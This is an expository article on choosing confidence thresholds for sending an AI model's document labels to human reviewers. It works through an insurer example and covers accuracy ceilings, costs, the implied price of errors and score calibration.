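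For the insurer's clerks, the rare event is a wrong label. Wrong labels make up a larger share of the escalated documents than of all documents, but that share falls as the threshold rises, from 23 percent of the labels below 0.85 to 12 percent of those below 0.98. A value of h measured at a low threshold may therefore be too optimistic for a high one.

Vigilance can fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes with no visible sign. They fixed 12 of 24 such mistakes when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly since the visible failure. The samples are small, and the authors call the evidence suggestive.

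A confidence threshold also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026), it sent a disproportionate share of malignant cases to review. In a chest X-ray experiment by Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, reported in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a threshold that escalated 10 percent of all images escalated 48 percent of those in the rare class.

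They then tested how an unbalanced queue affects people's accuracy. Each of 226 participants sorted 150 escalated images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Those who saw equal numbers of both were right 75 percent of the time. Those who saw a 90–10 split were right 65 or 66 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell only on the common class. Accuracy did not decline over the session, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

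This looks like the opposite of the result for blood cells, possibly because the instructions differed. The students knew how common cancerous cells were, but nobody told the galaxy sorters that their images were unbalanced. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. They suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven, which would take almost no effort.

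### The highest accuracy that review can give

Once the insurer has measured h, it can work out whether any threshold will meet its target. Suppose it raises the threshold slightly, from t to t + dt. The documents in that narrow band pass from the model, which gets a share t of them right, to the clerks, who get a share h right. If f(t) is the density of documents at confidence t, system accuracy changes by

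(h − t) × f(t) × dt

The change is positive when t is below h and negative when t is above h. If confidence is calibrated and h is the same for every document, system accuracy therefore peaks at t = h, whatever the distribution of scores. Raising t beyond h increases the cost of review and lowers accuracy.

In the worked example, system accuracy at threshold t is

0.9 × (1 − t^10) + h × t^9

Replacing t with h gives the ceiling, the highest system accuracy that any threshold can produce:

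ceiling = (9 + h^10) / 10

| Reviewer accuracy | Ceiling | Escalated share at the ceiling | Cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98.2% | 83% | $1.69 |
| 95% | 96.0% | 63% | $1.28 |
| 93% | 94.8% | 52% | $1.06 |
| 90% | 93.5% | 39% | $0.79 |

With clerks who are right 98 percent of the time, the ceiling is slightly above what they would achieve by reviewing everything, because the model is more accurate than they are on the 17 percent of documents with confidence above 0.98. With clerks who are right 93 percent of the time, the ceiling is 94.8 percent, so no amount of spending on review would meet a 95 percent target. Sending them every document would cost $2.02 per document and lower accuracy to 93 percent. Setting the ceiling to 0.95 gives h^10 = 0.5, so reviewers need an accuracy h of at least about 93.3 percent for the target to be reachable.

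Real reviewers won't have the same h at every confidence level, so the insurer can compare the clerks with the model within each confidence band and escalate only the bands where the clerks are more accurate. If the lowest band consists of photographs too blurred for anyone to read, review may add little there, and the ceiling will be lower than the formula suggests.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) provides a test with real scores, although the reviewer was a second AI model. The first model answered 92.7 percent of 1,218 questions correctly on its own, and the second 87.5 percent. Sending the 10 percent of questions with the lowest confidence to the second model raised combined accuracy to 93.4 percent, a gain of eight questions. Sending half of them lowered it to 87.7 percent. For another version of the first model, which scored 94.1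 percent alone, sending even 10 percent lowered accuracy to 92.9 percent.

A perfect rule for choosing which questions to pass on would have reached 95.7 percent accuracy in the main test. The second model was right on 37 questions that the first got wrong, so no confidence score could have added more than 37 correct answers. The insurer can do the same count on its labelled sample. If more than 5 percent of documents have wrong answers from both the clerks and the model, choosing between those answers cannot produce 95 percent accuracy.

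### When the target is out of reach

Better reviewing is the most direct remedy. Raising the clerks' accuracy from 93 to 95 percent raises the ceiling from 94.8 to 96.0 percent. Clerks might become more accurate with more time per document, better training, or evidence they can check quickly, like the quotations in the legal experiment. Practice with known answers can also help. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20 percent in the unlabelled images but varied it in the images that came with feedback. Raising that share from 20 to 50 percent reduced misses but increased false alarms, so whether it helps depends on which mistake is more serious.

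Adding a second reviewer can improve accuracy, but it costs more. If two clerks who are each right 93 percent of the time label every escalated document separately and a third settles disagreements, the majority is right 98.6 percent of the time. Each escalated document then takes 2.13 reviews on average. The 95 percent target can be met again, at about twice the running cost of single clerks who are right 98 percent of the time. Breast screening has long used this arrangement. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* notes that double reading finds more cancers but doubles the radiologists' workload. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* points out that disagreements also need a joint discussion or an arbiter.

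The 98.6 percent figure assumes that the clerks err independently. If the same misleading layout fools all of them, extra opinions add little. Extra opinions can even do harm when most people get a case wrong. Among the students who missed 51 percent of the rare cancerous cells, a majority vote of seven missed more of those cells than a single student did.

A better model can help even if the clerks don't improve. For score curves of the same family as the example's, the ceiling is

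a + (1 − a) × h^(1 / (1 − a))

If clerks are 93 percent accurate, raising the model's base accuracy from 90 to 91 percent raises the highest overall accuracy the system can reach from 94.8 to just over 95.0 percent. That barely meets the target, and only if about half the documents go to review, but near the limit even a small gain in the model can make the target reachable.

The insurer can also lower the target, or keep 95 percent only for the documents that determine a payment. If its clerks used to review everything and were right 93 percent of the time, a target of 94 percent would still be higher than the old process's accuracy.

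## Calculating the cheapest threshold

With clerks who are right 98 percent of the time, the insurer can meet its 95 percent target at many thresholds. To find the cheapest, it needs to know which documents to review first and how many reviews the target requires.

### Why the least confident documents go first

Reviewing a document with confidence p adds h − p right labels on average, because the clerk's chance of being right replaces the model's.

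Suppose the insurer can review only one of two documents, one with confidence 0.70 and the other with 0.90. Reviewing the 0.90 document gives an expected 0.70 + 0.98 = 1.68 correct labels, while reviewing the 0.70 document gives 0.98 + 0.90 = 1.88. Either review costs $2, so choosing the 0.70 document adds 0.20 expected correct labels at no extra cost. The gain equals the difference in confidence because h (0.98 here) cancels out.

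The same swap improves any plan that automates one document while a clerk reviews another with a higher confidence score. Under the best plan, the clerk therefore reviews every document below some confidence level and none above it. Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, prove that for a small language model backed by a larger one, no rule based on the score alone can beat a single threshold if accuracy never falls as the score rises. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, uses a similar argument to reach the same result for a cascade.

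### The lowest threshold that meets the target

Raising the threshold t can only add reviews, so it never lowers the cost per document, c_m + e·c_h. The cheapest threshold is therefore the lowest one that meets the target.

This remains true when reviewers make mistakes, as Charalampakos and colleagues also show, although accuracy may then rise and later fall as the threshold goes up. If the insurer's clerks were right only 94 percent of the time, for example, every threshold from about 0.898 to 0.974 would meet the 95 percent target, but the cost would range from $0.78 a document at the lower end to $1.60 at the upper end. A search should therefore start from the lowest threshold and stop at the first one that meets the target.

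In the worked example, the model contributes 0.9 × (1 − t^10) to system accuracy, which is the integral of p × 9p^8 from t to 1, and the clerks contribute 0.98 × t^9. The cheapest threshold solves

0.9 × (1 − t^10) + 0.98 × t^9 = 0.95

which simplifies to

t^9 × (0.98 − 0.9t) = 0.05

There is no neat formula for t, but trial and error finds it quickly. A threshold of 0.850 gives 0.0498 on the left-hand side, slightly too little, and 0.851 gives 0.0501. The solution is 0.8506, or about 0.851. The escalated share is then 23.3 percent, and the model is right on 94.1 percent of the automated documents. The running cost is

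$0.02 + 0.233 × $2 = $0.49

per document, compared with $2 if clerks did all the work without a model.

The next table follows 1,000 documents as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Documents reviewed | Model's errors left | Clerks' errors | All errors | Cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | $0.02 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 85 | 1 | 86 | $0.10 |
| 0.80 | 134 | 62 | 3 | 65 | $0.29 |
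| 0.851 | 233 | 45 | 5 | 50 | $0.49 |
| 0.90 | 387 | 26 | 8 | 34 | $0.79 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 20 | $2.02 |

The first 40 reviews remove 14 errors, or about three reviews per error. Between thresholds of 0.851 and 0.90, removing 16 errors takes 154 reviews, or nearly ten per error.

The threshold alone says little about how much review an organisation will need. Charalampakos and colleagues work through a case in which confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the second stage never errs. The errors that remain are then (1 − t)² / 2 of all cases, so a 95 percent target gives

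t = 1 − √(2 × 0.05) = 0.684

That threshold is lower than the insurer's, but it escalates 68 percent of cases because half of that model's answers are wrong before escalation.

### The same calculation on real data

An organisation with a labelled sample doesn't need a formula for its scores. It can count errors instead, which is how Charalampakos and colleagues set thresholds in practice. For each document in the sample, the insurer needs the model's confidence, the model's label, a clerk's label and the right answer. It then proceeds as follows:

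1. Sort the documents from least to most confident.
2. Count the model's errors in the whole sample. If the count is already within the target, no review is necessary.
3. Go down the list, moving one document at a time from the model to the clerk. Subtract one from the count if the model got the document wrong, and add one if the clerk did.
4. Stop as soon as the count is within the target. The confidence of the next document on the list is the threshold.

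With 1,000 documents and a 95 percent target, the insurer stops when 50 errors remain. If clerks have labelled only some of the sample, it can add 1 − h for each document it moves, using h measured on documents of similar confidence. For a target on automated cases, it counts only the model's errors on the documents still on the list and divides by the number of those documents.

A threshold escalates either all the documents with the same score or none of them. This matters when a model gives only round scores. Suppose 58 errors remain after the insurer has escalated everything below 0.90, and 200 documents score exactly 0.90. Each further review removes 0.08 of an error on average, so 100 reviews would bring the count down to the target of 50. If the insurer escalated all 200, it would pay for 100 unnecessary reviews. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the best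 rule is to choose at random among the tied cases, so the insurer would send a random half of the 200 to a clerk.

The count depends only on the order of the scores. If overconfidence makes a model's scores too high without changing their order, such as 0.99 where 0.90 would be correct, the procedure selects the same documents and sets a higher threshold.

A threshold that just meets the target on the sample may narrowly miss it on new cases, so the insurer will want some margin for sampling error. Charalampakos and colleagues tested their procedure on questions about Wikipedia passages, with the larger model's performance as the target. The threshold cut computing cost by 27 percent compared with using the larger model throughout. On questions held back for testing, the answers scored 0.64 for similarity to the reference answers, just short of the larger model's 0.65.

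The threshold the count gives sometimes requires more reviews than the staff can do. If the insurer's clerks can review at most 20 percent of documents, the highest threshold they can handle is 0.836, and system accuracy reaches only 94.5 percent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* requires a threshold to meet both the target and the limit on reviews. If none does, the paper concludes that the system isn't fit to decide cases on its own under that policy. It also rules out relaxing the threshold after seeing the errors in the final test.

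### What the costs change

Costs don't affect the threshold that a target sets, so doubling the price of a review to $4 would leave the threshold at 0.851 and raise the running cost from $0.49 to $0.95 a document. Kotte shows the same effect in a cascade of two models. When the larger model's cost rose from about three to ten times that of the smaller model, the threshold stayed the same, but the average cost of a query rose from 2.08 to 5.81 times the cost of running the smaller model.

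Even when reviews are expensive, an organisation can't review less without missing its target, because it already does only as many reviews as the target requires. The expense is a reason to look for a better model or to reconsider the target.

The costs do determine whether the model is worth using at all. Without it, the insurer would pay c_h for every document. With it, the insurer pays c_m + e·c_h, which is lower only if

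c_m < (1 − e) × c_h

In the worked example, the limit is 0.767 × $2, or $1.53 a document. Even the most expensive models cost about $0.06 for a document of this length, so the insurer could afford a system that makes many calls per document. After paying $0.02 for the model, the insurer saves $1.51 a document. If setup cost $50,000, the insurer would recover that after about 33,000 documents.

That limit applies if an escalated document takes no longer to review than an average one. If an escalated review costs $3.50 and an average one costs $1.96, as in the earlier figures for slow documents, the limit falls to $1.96 − 0.233 × $3.50, or $1.14.

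The test also counts all results that meet the target as equally good. Clerks working alone would get 98 percent of documents right, three points more than the combined system. If an error costs more than about $50, those three points are worth more than the $1.51 per document that the combined system saves. In that case the insurer should still keep the model but raise the threshold. At $50 an error, clerks working alone cost $3.00 a document including errors, while the combined system costs $2.99 at a threshold of 0.851 and $2.33 at 0.94.

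### When errors have a price

The threshold of 0.94 comes from comparing the expected cost of the two ways to handle a document. If the insurer accepts the model's label, it expects to lose (1 − p) × L to errors. If it escalates the document, it pays c_h for the review and expects to lose (1 − h) × L to the clerk's errors. Escalating is cheaper when

c_h + (1 − h) × L < (1 − p) × L

If each error costs L, escalating is cheaper when p < h − c_h/L. With L at $50, the threshold is 0.98 − 2/50 = 0.94.

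When reviewers are perfect, h is 1 and the threshold becomes 1 − c_h/L. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of when AI agents should hand a task to a person, proves that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other.

If errors are cheap, the rule sends very few documents to review. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which studies language models that moderate online content, sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. With perfect reviewers, that ratio gives a threshold of 0.36, and about one in 10,000 of the insurer's documents would score below it. If an error cost the insurer less than $2.04 ($2 / 0.98), no review would be worth its price.

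Unlike the counting procedure, this rule needs calibrated confidence, because it compares p directly with a ratio of costs. *Act or Escalate?* proves that a constant bias in the confidence estimates raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it more. Yu and colleagues warn that a miscalibrated score can lead to the wrong amount of review even when it ranks cases well.

An organisation may have both a reliability target and an estimate of what an error costs. It should work out both thresholds and use the higher one. If the threshold t rises slightly, the total cost per document, including errors, changes by

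(c_h − L × (h − t)) × f(t) × dt

where f(t) is the density of documents at confidence t. This is negative below h − c_h/L and positive above it, so the total cost falls until the threshold reaches the level the price justifies, and then rises. If that level already meets the target, the insurer should stop there. If not, it should go up to the target's threshold and no further.

| Cost of an error | Threshold from the price | Threshold from the target | Threshold to use | Cost per document | Cost including errors |
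|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.78 | 0.851 | 0.851 | $0.49 | $0.99 |
| $20 | 0.88 | 0.851 | 0.88 | $0.65 | $1.46 |
| $50 | 0.94 | 0.851 | 0.94 | $1.17 | $2.33 |

If each error costs $10, the insurer's cheapest threshold is 0.78, with a total cost of $0.94 a document. Meeting the reliability target therefore adds five cents a document. If each error costs $20, a threshold of 0.851 would bring the total to $1.49 a document, only two cents more than the cheapest threshold. Setting the threshold slightly too high or too low adds little cost, because reviewing a document near the cheapest threshold saves almost exactly as much as the review costs.

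### The implied price of an error

An insurer with a target but no estimate of L can turn the rule around and ask what cost of an error would justify the threshold it uses. Setting t = h − c_h/L and solving for L gives the implied price of an error:

implied price = c_h / (h − t)

In the worked example, preventing one error costs $2 / (0.98 − 0.851), or about $15.50. Each review costs $2, and a clerk who reviews a document with confidence 0.851 prevents 0.129 errors on average, so it takes nearly eight reviews to prevent one error.

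The equivalence between targets and prices holds in many settings. It rests on the Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to turn a limit into a price. In the proof by Charalampakos and colleagues, the multiplier equals the implied price given here. Zellinger and Thomson show that, under regularity conditions, trying every possible price finds every best combination of cost and accuracy. *UtilityBench* (2026), which tests how well language models decide whether to answer, likewise proves that a limit on the number of unneeded refusals is equivalent to a fixed price for each.

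The target is too lax if a real error costs more than the implied price, because one more review would save more than it costs. If an error costs less, the insurer is paying more for accuracy than it is worth. The insurer traced a sample of wrong labels and estimated that an error costs $20, with a plausible range of $14 to $32. Most of that range is above the implied price of $15, so the 95 percent target is probably a little lax.

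The implied price can reasonably exceed the insurer's own cost of an error. A regulator may have set the target to protect claimants, whose losses don't appear in the insurer's accounts. The managers and the regulator can then use the implied price to discuss the target. The price can rise steeply as the threshold approaches the reviewers' accuracy. It would be $67 at a threshold of 0.95 and $200 at 0.97.

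The average cost of preventing an error is a misleading substitute for the marginal cost. The insurer spends about $0.47 a document on reviews and prevents 0.05 errors, or about $9 for each error prevented. If an error costs $12, the reviews save money overall, but the last ones cost $15 for each error they prevent. The insurer would therefore do better to lower the threshold to 0.98 − 2/12, or 0.81, if the target allowed it.

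With a labelled sample, the insurer can estimate the implied price from the last documents it moved to the clerks. Suppose the model labelled 85 of the last 100 correctly and the clerks labelled 98 correctly. Those reviews cost $200 and prevented 13 errors, or about $15 per error. A difference of 13 could owe a good deal to chance, so a wider band of documents gives a more stable estimate.

### When reviewers' accuracy or costs vary

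The swap that puts the documents with the lowest model confidence first assumes that clerks are equally accurate on both documents and that both reviews cost the same. Either assumption may be false. If a photograph is so blurred that the model's confidence is 0.50 and a clerk would be right 55 percent of the time, reviewing it adds 0.05 correct labels on average. Reviewing a clear document with confidence 0.85, on which a clerk is right 98 percent of the time, adds 0.13. The clear document should go first, although the model is more confident about it. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that, for any given model, the best rule compares the model's expected loss with the human's on each case.

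Even if clerks do worse on hard documents, the least confident documents still gain most from review as long as the clerks' accuracy falls by less than the model's as confidence drops, because h − p still grows. The insurer then only needs to calculate the threshold using the clerks' accuracy on escalated documents. Kotte found that the larger model in his cascade scored 0.928 on the queries it received and 0.932 on all queries, so treating its accuracy as constant made little difference. People's accuracy may drop much further on escalated cases.

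When review costs vary as well, the insurer should rank documents by the number of errors prevented per dollar:

(h − p) / c_h

The insurer escalates documents in descending order of ratio until it meets the target. The ratio at which it stops is one divided by the implied price of an error. If the insurer has its own estimate of L and no target, it escalates every document whose ratio is above 1/L.

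Suppose half the documents are short forms that cost $1 to review and half are long ones that cost $3, with the same confidence scores and the same 98 percent reviewer accuracy in both halves. The average review of a document still costs $2, and a single threshold of 0.851 still meets the target. Ranking by the ratio amounts to setting a separate threshold for each half:

| Rule | Threshold, short forms | Threshold, long forms | Share reviewed | Cost per document |
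|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.851 | 0.851 | 23.3% | $0.49 |
| Errors prevented per dollar | 0.914 | 0.781 | 27.6% | $0.40 |

The clerks review more documents, but mostly cheap ones, and the insurer saves nearly a fifth of its running cost at the same accuracy. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) applies a similar rule to a choice between two models, sending each query to a slower reasoning model only when the expected improvement justifies the extra cost.

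The right ranking also depends on the constraint. Yu and colleagues fix the number of reviews instead of the accuracy, and rank cases by expected saving, (h − p) × L − c_h. A long form with a large expected saving may then rank above a short one whose review would prevent more errors per dollar, because each form uses one review.

Few organisations can estimate h and c_h for every case. The insurer can get much of the benefit by measuring both for a few document types, as long as it has enough labelled documents of each type to tell real differences from chance.

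## How the result changes with model accuracy, reviewer accuracy and the target

The insurer reviews 23 percent of its documents, at a running cost of $0.49 per document, when base accuracy is 90 percent, clerks are right 98 percent of the time and the target is 95 percent. The tables below vary one of these inputs at a time and keep the cost of a review at $2 and of a model call at $0.02.

### A higher target

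| Target | Threshold | Escalated share | Cost per document | Implied price of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.851 | 23.3% | $0.49 | $15 |
| 96% | 0.882 | 32.2% | $0.66 | $20 |
| 97% | 0.914 | 44.4% | $0.91 | $30 |
| 98% | 0.958 | 67.7% | $1.37 | $89 |

Raising the target from 95 to 96 percent takes about 90 more reviews per thousand documents, and raising it from 97 to 98 takes more than 230. The increase grows because a review at the threshold t adds h − t correct labels on average, and t rises as the insurer adds documents to the queue. Clerks prevent one error in about eight reviews at a threshold of 0.851, but need about 45 reviews to prevent one at 0.958.

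The implied price of an error also gives the price of accuracy. One more percentage point means preventing 0.01 errors per document, so

price of one more point = 0.01 × c_h / (h − t)

That comes to about 15 cents a document at a target of 95 percent, 30 cents at 97 and 89 cents at 98. The formula gives the price at the start of each step, and the price rises during the step, so moving from 95 to 96 percent costs between 15 and 20 cents.

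Chow's character reader had the same diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2015) applies his result to quantum physics, where an experimenter can discard a measurement instead of guessing which state produced it. Yu and colleagues prove that returns also diminish when some errors cost more than others, as long as the cases with the largest expected savings go to review first.

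Chow also found that the error rate at any threshold can be calculated from the shares of cases rejected at all the stricter thresholds. If its scores are well calibrated, the insurer could therefore plot the whole curve of accuracy against review without knowing any of the correct answers.

### Less accurate reviewers

| Reviewer accuracy | Threshold | Escalated share | Cost per document | Implied price of an error |
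|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.838 | 20.3% | $0.43 | $12 |
| 98% | 0.851 | 23.3% | $0.49 | $15 |
| 95% | 0.880 | 31.6% | $0.65 | $29 |
| 94% | 0.898 | 37.9% | $0.78 | $47 |
| 93% | none | target out of reach | – | – |

Perfect clerks would save the insurer only six cents a document. A drop in clerk accuracy changes the cost more, because less accurate clerks remove fewer errors per review. The insurer then has to send them more documents, and the model is more often right about those extra documents. If clerks are 93 percent accurate, the highest reliability the insurer can reach is below the target.

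If the threshold stays the same, system accuracy changes by the change in reviewer accuracy multiplied by the share of cases escalated. In the Columbia River simulation, 44 percent of days went to review. Review raised accuracy from 92.7 to 93.6 percent when reviewers were right 95 percent of the time, but lowered it to 91.3 percent when they were right 90 percent of the time.

Reviewers' average accuracy can overstate the gain from escalation. In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a model and paid online raters checked 1,918 sentences from AI answers for factual accuracy. The model was right on 87.7 percent, and the majority vote of the raters, about five per sentence, was right on 80.6 percent. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the raters were right on 71.3 percent and the model on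 60.5 percent. Escalating those sentences raised system accuracy to 89.3 percent, a gain of 1.6 points. An estimate based on the raters' overall accuracy would have been 2.9 points.

The raters' overall accuracy of 0.806 would also have led to a poor threshold. System accuracy should peak where the threshold equals reviewer accuracy, which suggests escalating everything below 0.806, but in the experiment the model and raters together beat the model alone only at thresholds below 0.74. Giving the raters better support improved accuracy more than finely adjusting the threshold did. When Jain and colleagues showed them search results and quotations without the model's verdict, system accuracy rose to 91.3 percent, more than doubling the original gain.

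### A better or worse model

Models with different base accuracies have different score distributions. In the example's family of curves, the share of documents scoring below t is t^4 for a model that is right 80 percent of the time, t^9 at 90 percent and t^19 at 95 percent.

| Base accuracy | Threshold | Escalated share | Fewest reviews possible | Cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.830 | 47.5% | 15.3% | $0.97 |
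| 85% | 0.843 | 37.9% | 10.2% | $0.78 |
| 90% | 0.851 | 23.3% | 5.1% | $0.49 |
| 94% | 0.825 | 4.9% | 1.0% | $0.12 |
| 95% | 0 | 0% | 0% | $0.02 |

The threshold hardly moves until review becomes unnecessary, while the workload falls from nearly half of all documents to none.

The fourth column is the share the clerks would have to read if the score picked out only the model's errors, which is (R − a) / h. The remaining reviews go to documents that the model labelled correctly but was unsure about. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) measured the same gap for a language model that works out which courses of treatment cancer patients have had. To reduce the remaining error to 5 percent, people had to review 82 percent of patients when choosing at random and 45 percent when using the study's best score,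 and they would have had to review 30 percent with a perfect ranking.

Each point of model accuracy saves about five cents a document between 80 and 90 percent, and about nine cents between 90 and 95 percent. The first gains save less because the weaker model sends almost half its documents to clerks, and getting a document right saves nothing if a clerk reads it anyway. The stronger model's improvements fall mostly on documents that nobody would have checked. A better model is worth paying for only if its extra cost is less than these savings.

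Real models show a similar slope. Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, used about 20,000 questions in 27 European languages to test three models that choose from a fixed list of answers. The next table gives the share of questions a person would have to review to keep the error rate on automated cases within 5 percent.

| Base accuracy | Escalated share, Zuse | Escalated share, example's curve |
|---|---|---|
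| 81.2% | 39% | 61% |
| 84.1% | 33% | 54% |
| 87.5% | 23% | 43% |

The Zuse models need much less review than the example's curve predicts, but each added point of accuracy reduces review by a similar amount, 2.5 percentage points for the models and 2.9 for the curve. Imam, whose company sells the models, chose each threshold on the same answers he scored, which makes the results look better than they would on new answers. When he applied a threshold chosen on one sample of English questions to another sample, the error rate was 8.9 percent instead of 5 percent.

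When guessing is easy, base accuracy can also overstate how many answers can go unreviewed. On a test of Nordic grammar with two equally common answers, the largest Zuse model was right 72.6 percent of the time, but only 8 percent of its answers could go unreviewed, compared with about 25 percent on the example's curve. On Swiss court rulings, it was right 78.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than always answering no would have been, and only 1.5 percent of its answers could go unreviewed. Across Imam's tests, the share that could go unreviewed followed accuracy above guessing more closely than plain accuracy. An insurer whose uploads are 80 percent invoices should therefore discount its model's base accuracy, because always guessing "invoice" would be right 80 percent of the time.

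### How a one-point mistake grows

The inputs also interact. Suppose the insurer believes its clerks are right 98 percent of the time, but the true figure is 97 percent. To meet a target of 95 percent, it has to solve t^9 × (0.97 − 0.9t) = 0.05. The threshold is then 0.859, and the escalated share is 25.3 percent. For a target of 97 percent, the right-hand side is 0.07, the threshold is 0.934 and the escalated share is 54.1 percent.

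| Target | Cost, clerks 98% right | Cost, clerks 97% right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $0.49 | $0.53 | $0.04 |
| 97% | $0.91 | $1.10 | $0.19 |
| 98% | $1.37 | target out of reach | – |

The same mistake costs nearly five times as much at the higher target. If the insurer overestimates its clerks by a small amount δ, system accuracy falls short by e × δ, and making that up costs c_h / (h − t) per unit. The extra cost per document is therefore roughly

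e × δ × c_h / (h − t)

Close to the ceiling, e is larger and h − t is smaller, and both changes raise the cost. For a one-point mistake at the 97 percent target, the formula gives only 13 cents, which is too low because the price keeps rising while the insurer catches up.

### The calculation on a published curve

These results all depend on an invented distribution of scores. A published curve of accuracy against the share of cases automated can be used to check them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* points out that accuracy on automated cases means little without the share they make up.

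*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* gives such a curve for the model described earlier, which answered 92.7 percent of 1,218 questions correctly. Each question asks whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Of the model's 89 errors, 25 were among its 975 most confident answers, and none were among its 427 most confident.

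Suppose people who are right 98 percent of the time review the other 243 answers at $2 each. The model contributes 950 right answers and the reviewers about 238, for a system accuracy of 97.5 percent. Each question costs $0.42 with the example's model cost, or $0.40 with the $0.0003 that the model actually cost on a rented processor. The next table compares the published curve with the example's curve at the same base accuracy.

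| | Published curve | Example's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the most confident 80% | 25 | 44 |
| Errors among the most confident 35% | 0 | 7 |
| System accuracy with 20% escalated | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| System accuracy with 65% escalated | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Escalated share for a 95% target | under 10% | 12% |
| Escalated share for a 98% target | under 38% | 57% |

The shares for the published curve are upper limits. Reviewing a random 116 of the 243 least confident answers would reach 95 percent on average, and reviewing them in order from the lowest score should take fewer.

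The real scores separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply than the example's curve does. The least confident fifth of answers contains 72 percent of the model's errors, compared with half on the example's curve, and 79 percent of the real scores are above 0.933, compared with 58 percent. The example therefore overstates the cost of review for this model, especially at high targets. At a 98 percent target, its estimate is $1.15 a question, when $0.77 would be enough.

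One model's curve can be better than another's even when their base accuracy is the same. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, put 524 questions to 20 models and asked each model whether it would keep its answer and whether it would bet on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also right 92.7 percent of the time. If the least confident fifth of its answers were escalated to the same reviewers, system accuracy would be 96.9 percent, between the two curves in the table. The two yes-or-no questions give only four levels of confidence, so many answers are tied.

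The top of the published curve is less certain than it looks, because zero errors in 427 answers is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.7 percent. The model is also slightly overconfident at high scores. Its 966 answers with scores above 0.933 had an average confidence of 98.4 percent, which implies about 15 errors, but it made 25. An organisation that used Chow's shortcut to draw the curve from the scores alone would have overestimated system accuracy by nearly a percentage point.

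The assumption about reviewer accuracy matters more. The model was right on only 74 percent of the 243 least confident answers, and some of those questions are probably hard for people too. If reviewers were right on 85 percent of them instead of 98 percent, system accuracy would fall from 97.5 to 95 percent.

### Which input to measure most carefully

A one-point error in reviewer accuracy shifts system accuracy by e points, and a one-point error in the accuracy of automated cases shifts it by 1 − e. In the worked example those are 0.23 and 0.77. The insurer should therefore usually spend its first labels on documents the model is confident about, with these exceptions:

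| Situation | Measure most carefully | Reason in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone almost meets the target | Base accuracy | A fall from 95 to 94 percent raises the cost from $0.02 to $0.12 a document |
| The target is near the ceiling, or more than half of cases go to review | Reviewer accuracy on escalated cases | One point less costs $0.19 a document at a 97 percent target and puts 98 percent out of reach |
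| The organisation can still choose its target | Cost of an error | Going from 97 to 98 percent makes sense only if an error costs well over $30 |

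## Choosing and calibrating the confidence score

The insurer in the worked example reviews 23.3 percent of its documents because its confidence score separates right labels from wrong ones moderately well. With the same model, clerks and target, a useless score would raise that share to 62.5 percent, and a perfect one would lower it to 5.1 percent.

All three figures come from the same sum. The model alone is five points short of the target, and each review adds the clerks' accuracy minus the model's accuracy on the documents it escalates:

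escalated share = (R − a) / (h − model's accuracy on escalated documents)

| Confidence score | Model's accuracy on escalated documents | Escalated share | Cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 90% | 0.05 / (0.98 − 0.90) = 62.5% | $1.27 |
| Worked example | 76.55% | 0.05 / (0.98 − 0.7655) = 23.3% | $0.49 |
| Perfect | 0% | 0.05 / (0.98 − 0) = 5.1% | $0.12 |

Escalating by a useless score is the same as picking documents at random, so the clerks mostly reread labels that were already right. A perfect score would send them only errors, which would save the insurer more than 35 cents per document compared with its current score. For comparison, a model call costs two cents.

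### Ranking and calibration

The rows of that table differ in ranking, the tendency of wrong answers to score lower than right ones. Researchers usually measure ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The score in the worked example has an AUROC of 0.76.

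An accurate model can still give confidence scores that barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google, answered 89.2 percent of a set of science questions correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509. An organisation that escalated by that score would be close to the first row of the table. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that play a computer game and can pass a decision to a slower model. For the two most accurate fast models without special training, escalating by confidence was no better than escalating at random.

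A score's calibration is separate from how well it ranks documents. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. If a model that is right 90 percent of the time gave every document a confidence of 0.90, its calibration error would be zero, but the score would be useless for choosing which documents to review. Halving all the insurer's scores would make them very badly calibrated without changing how they rank the documents.

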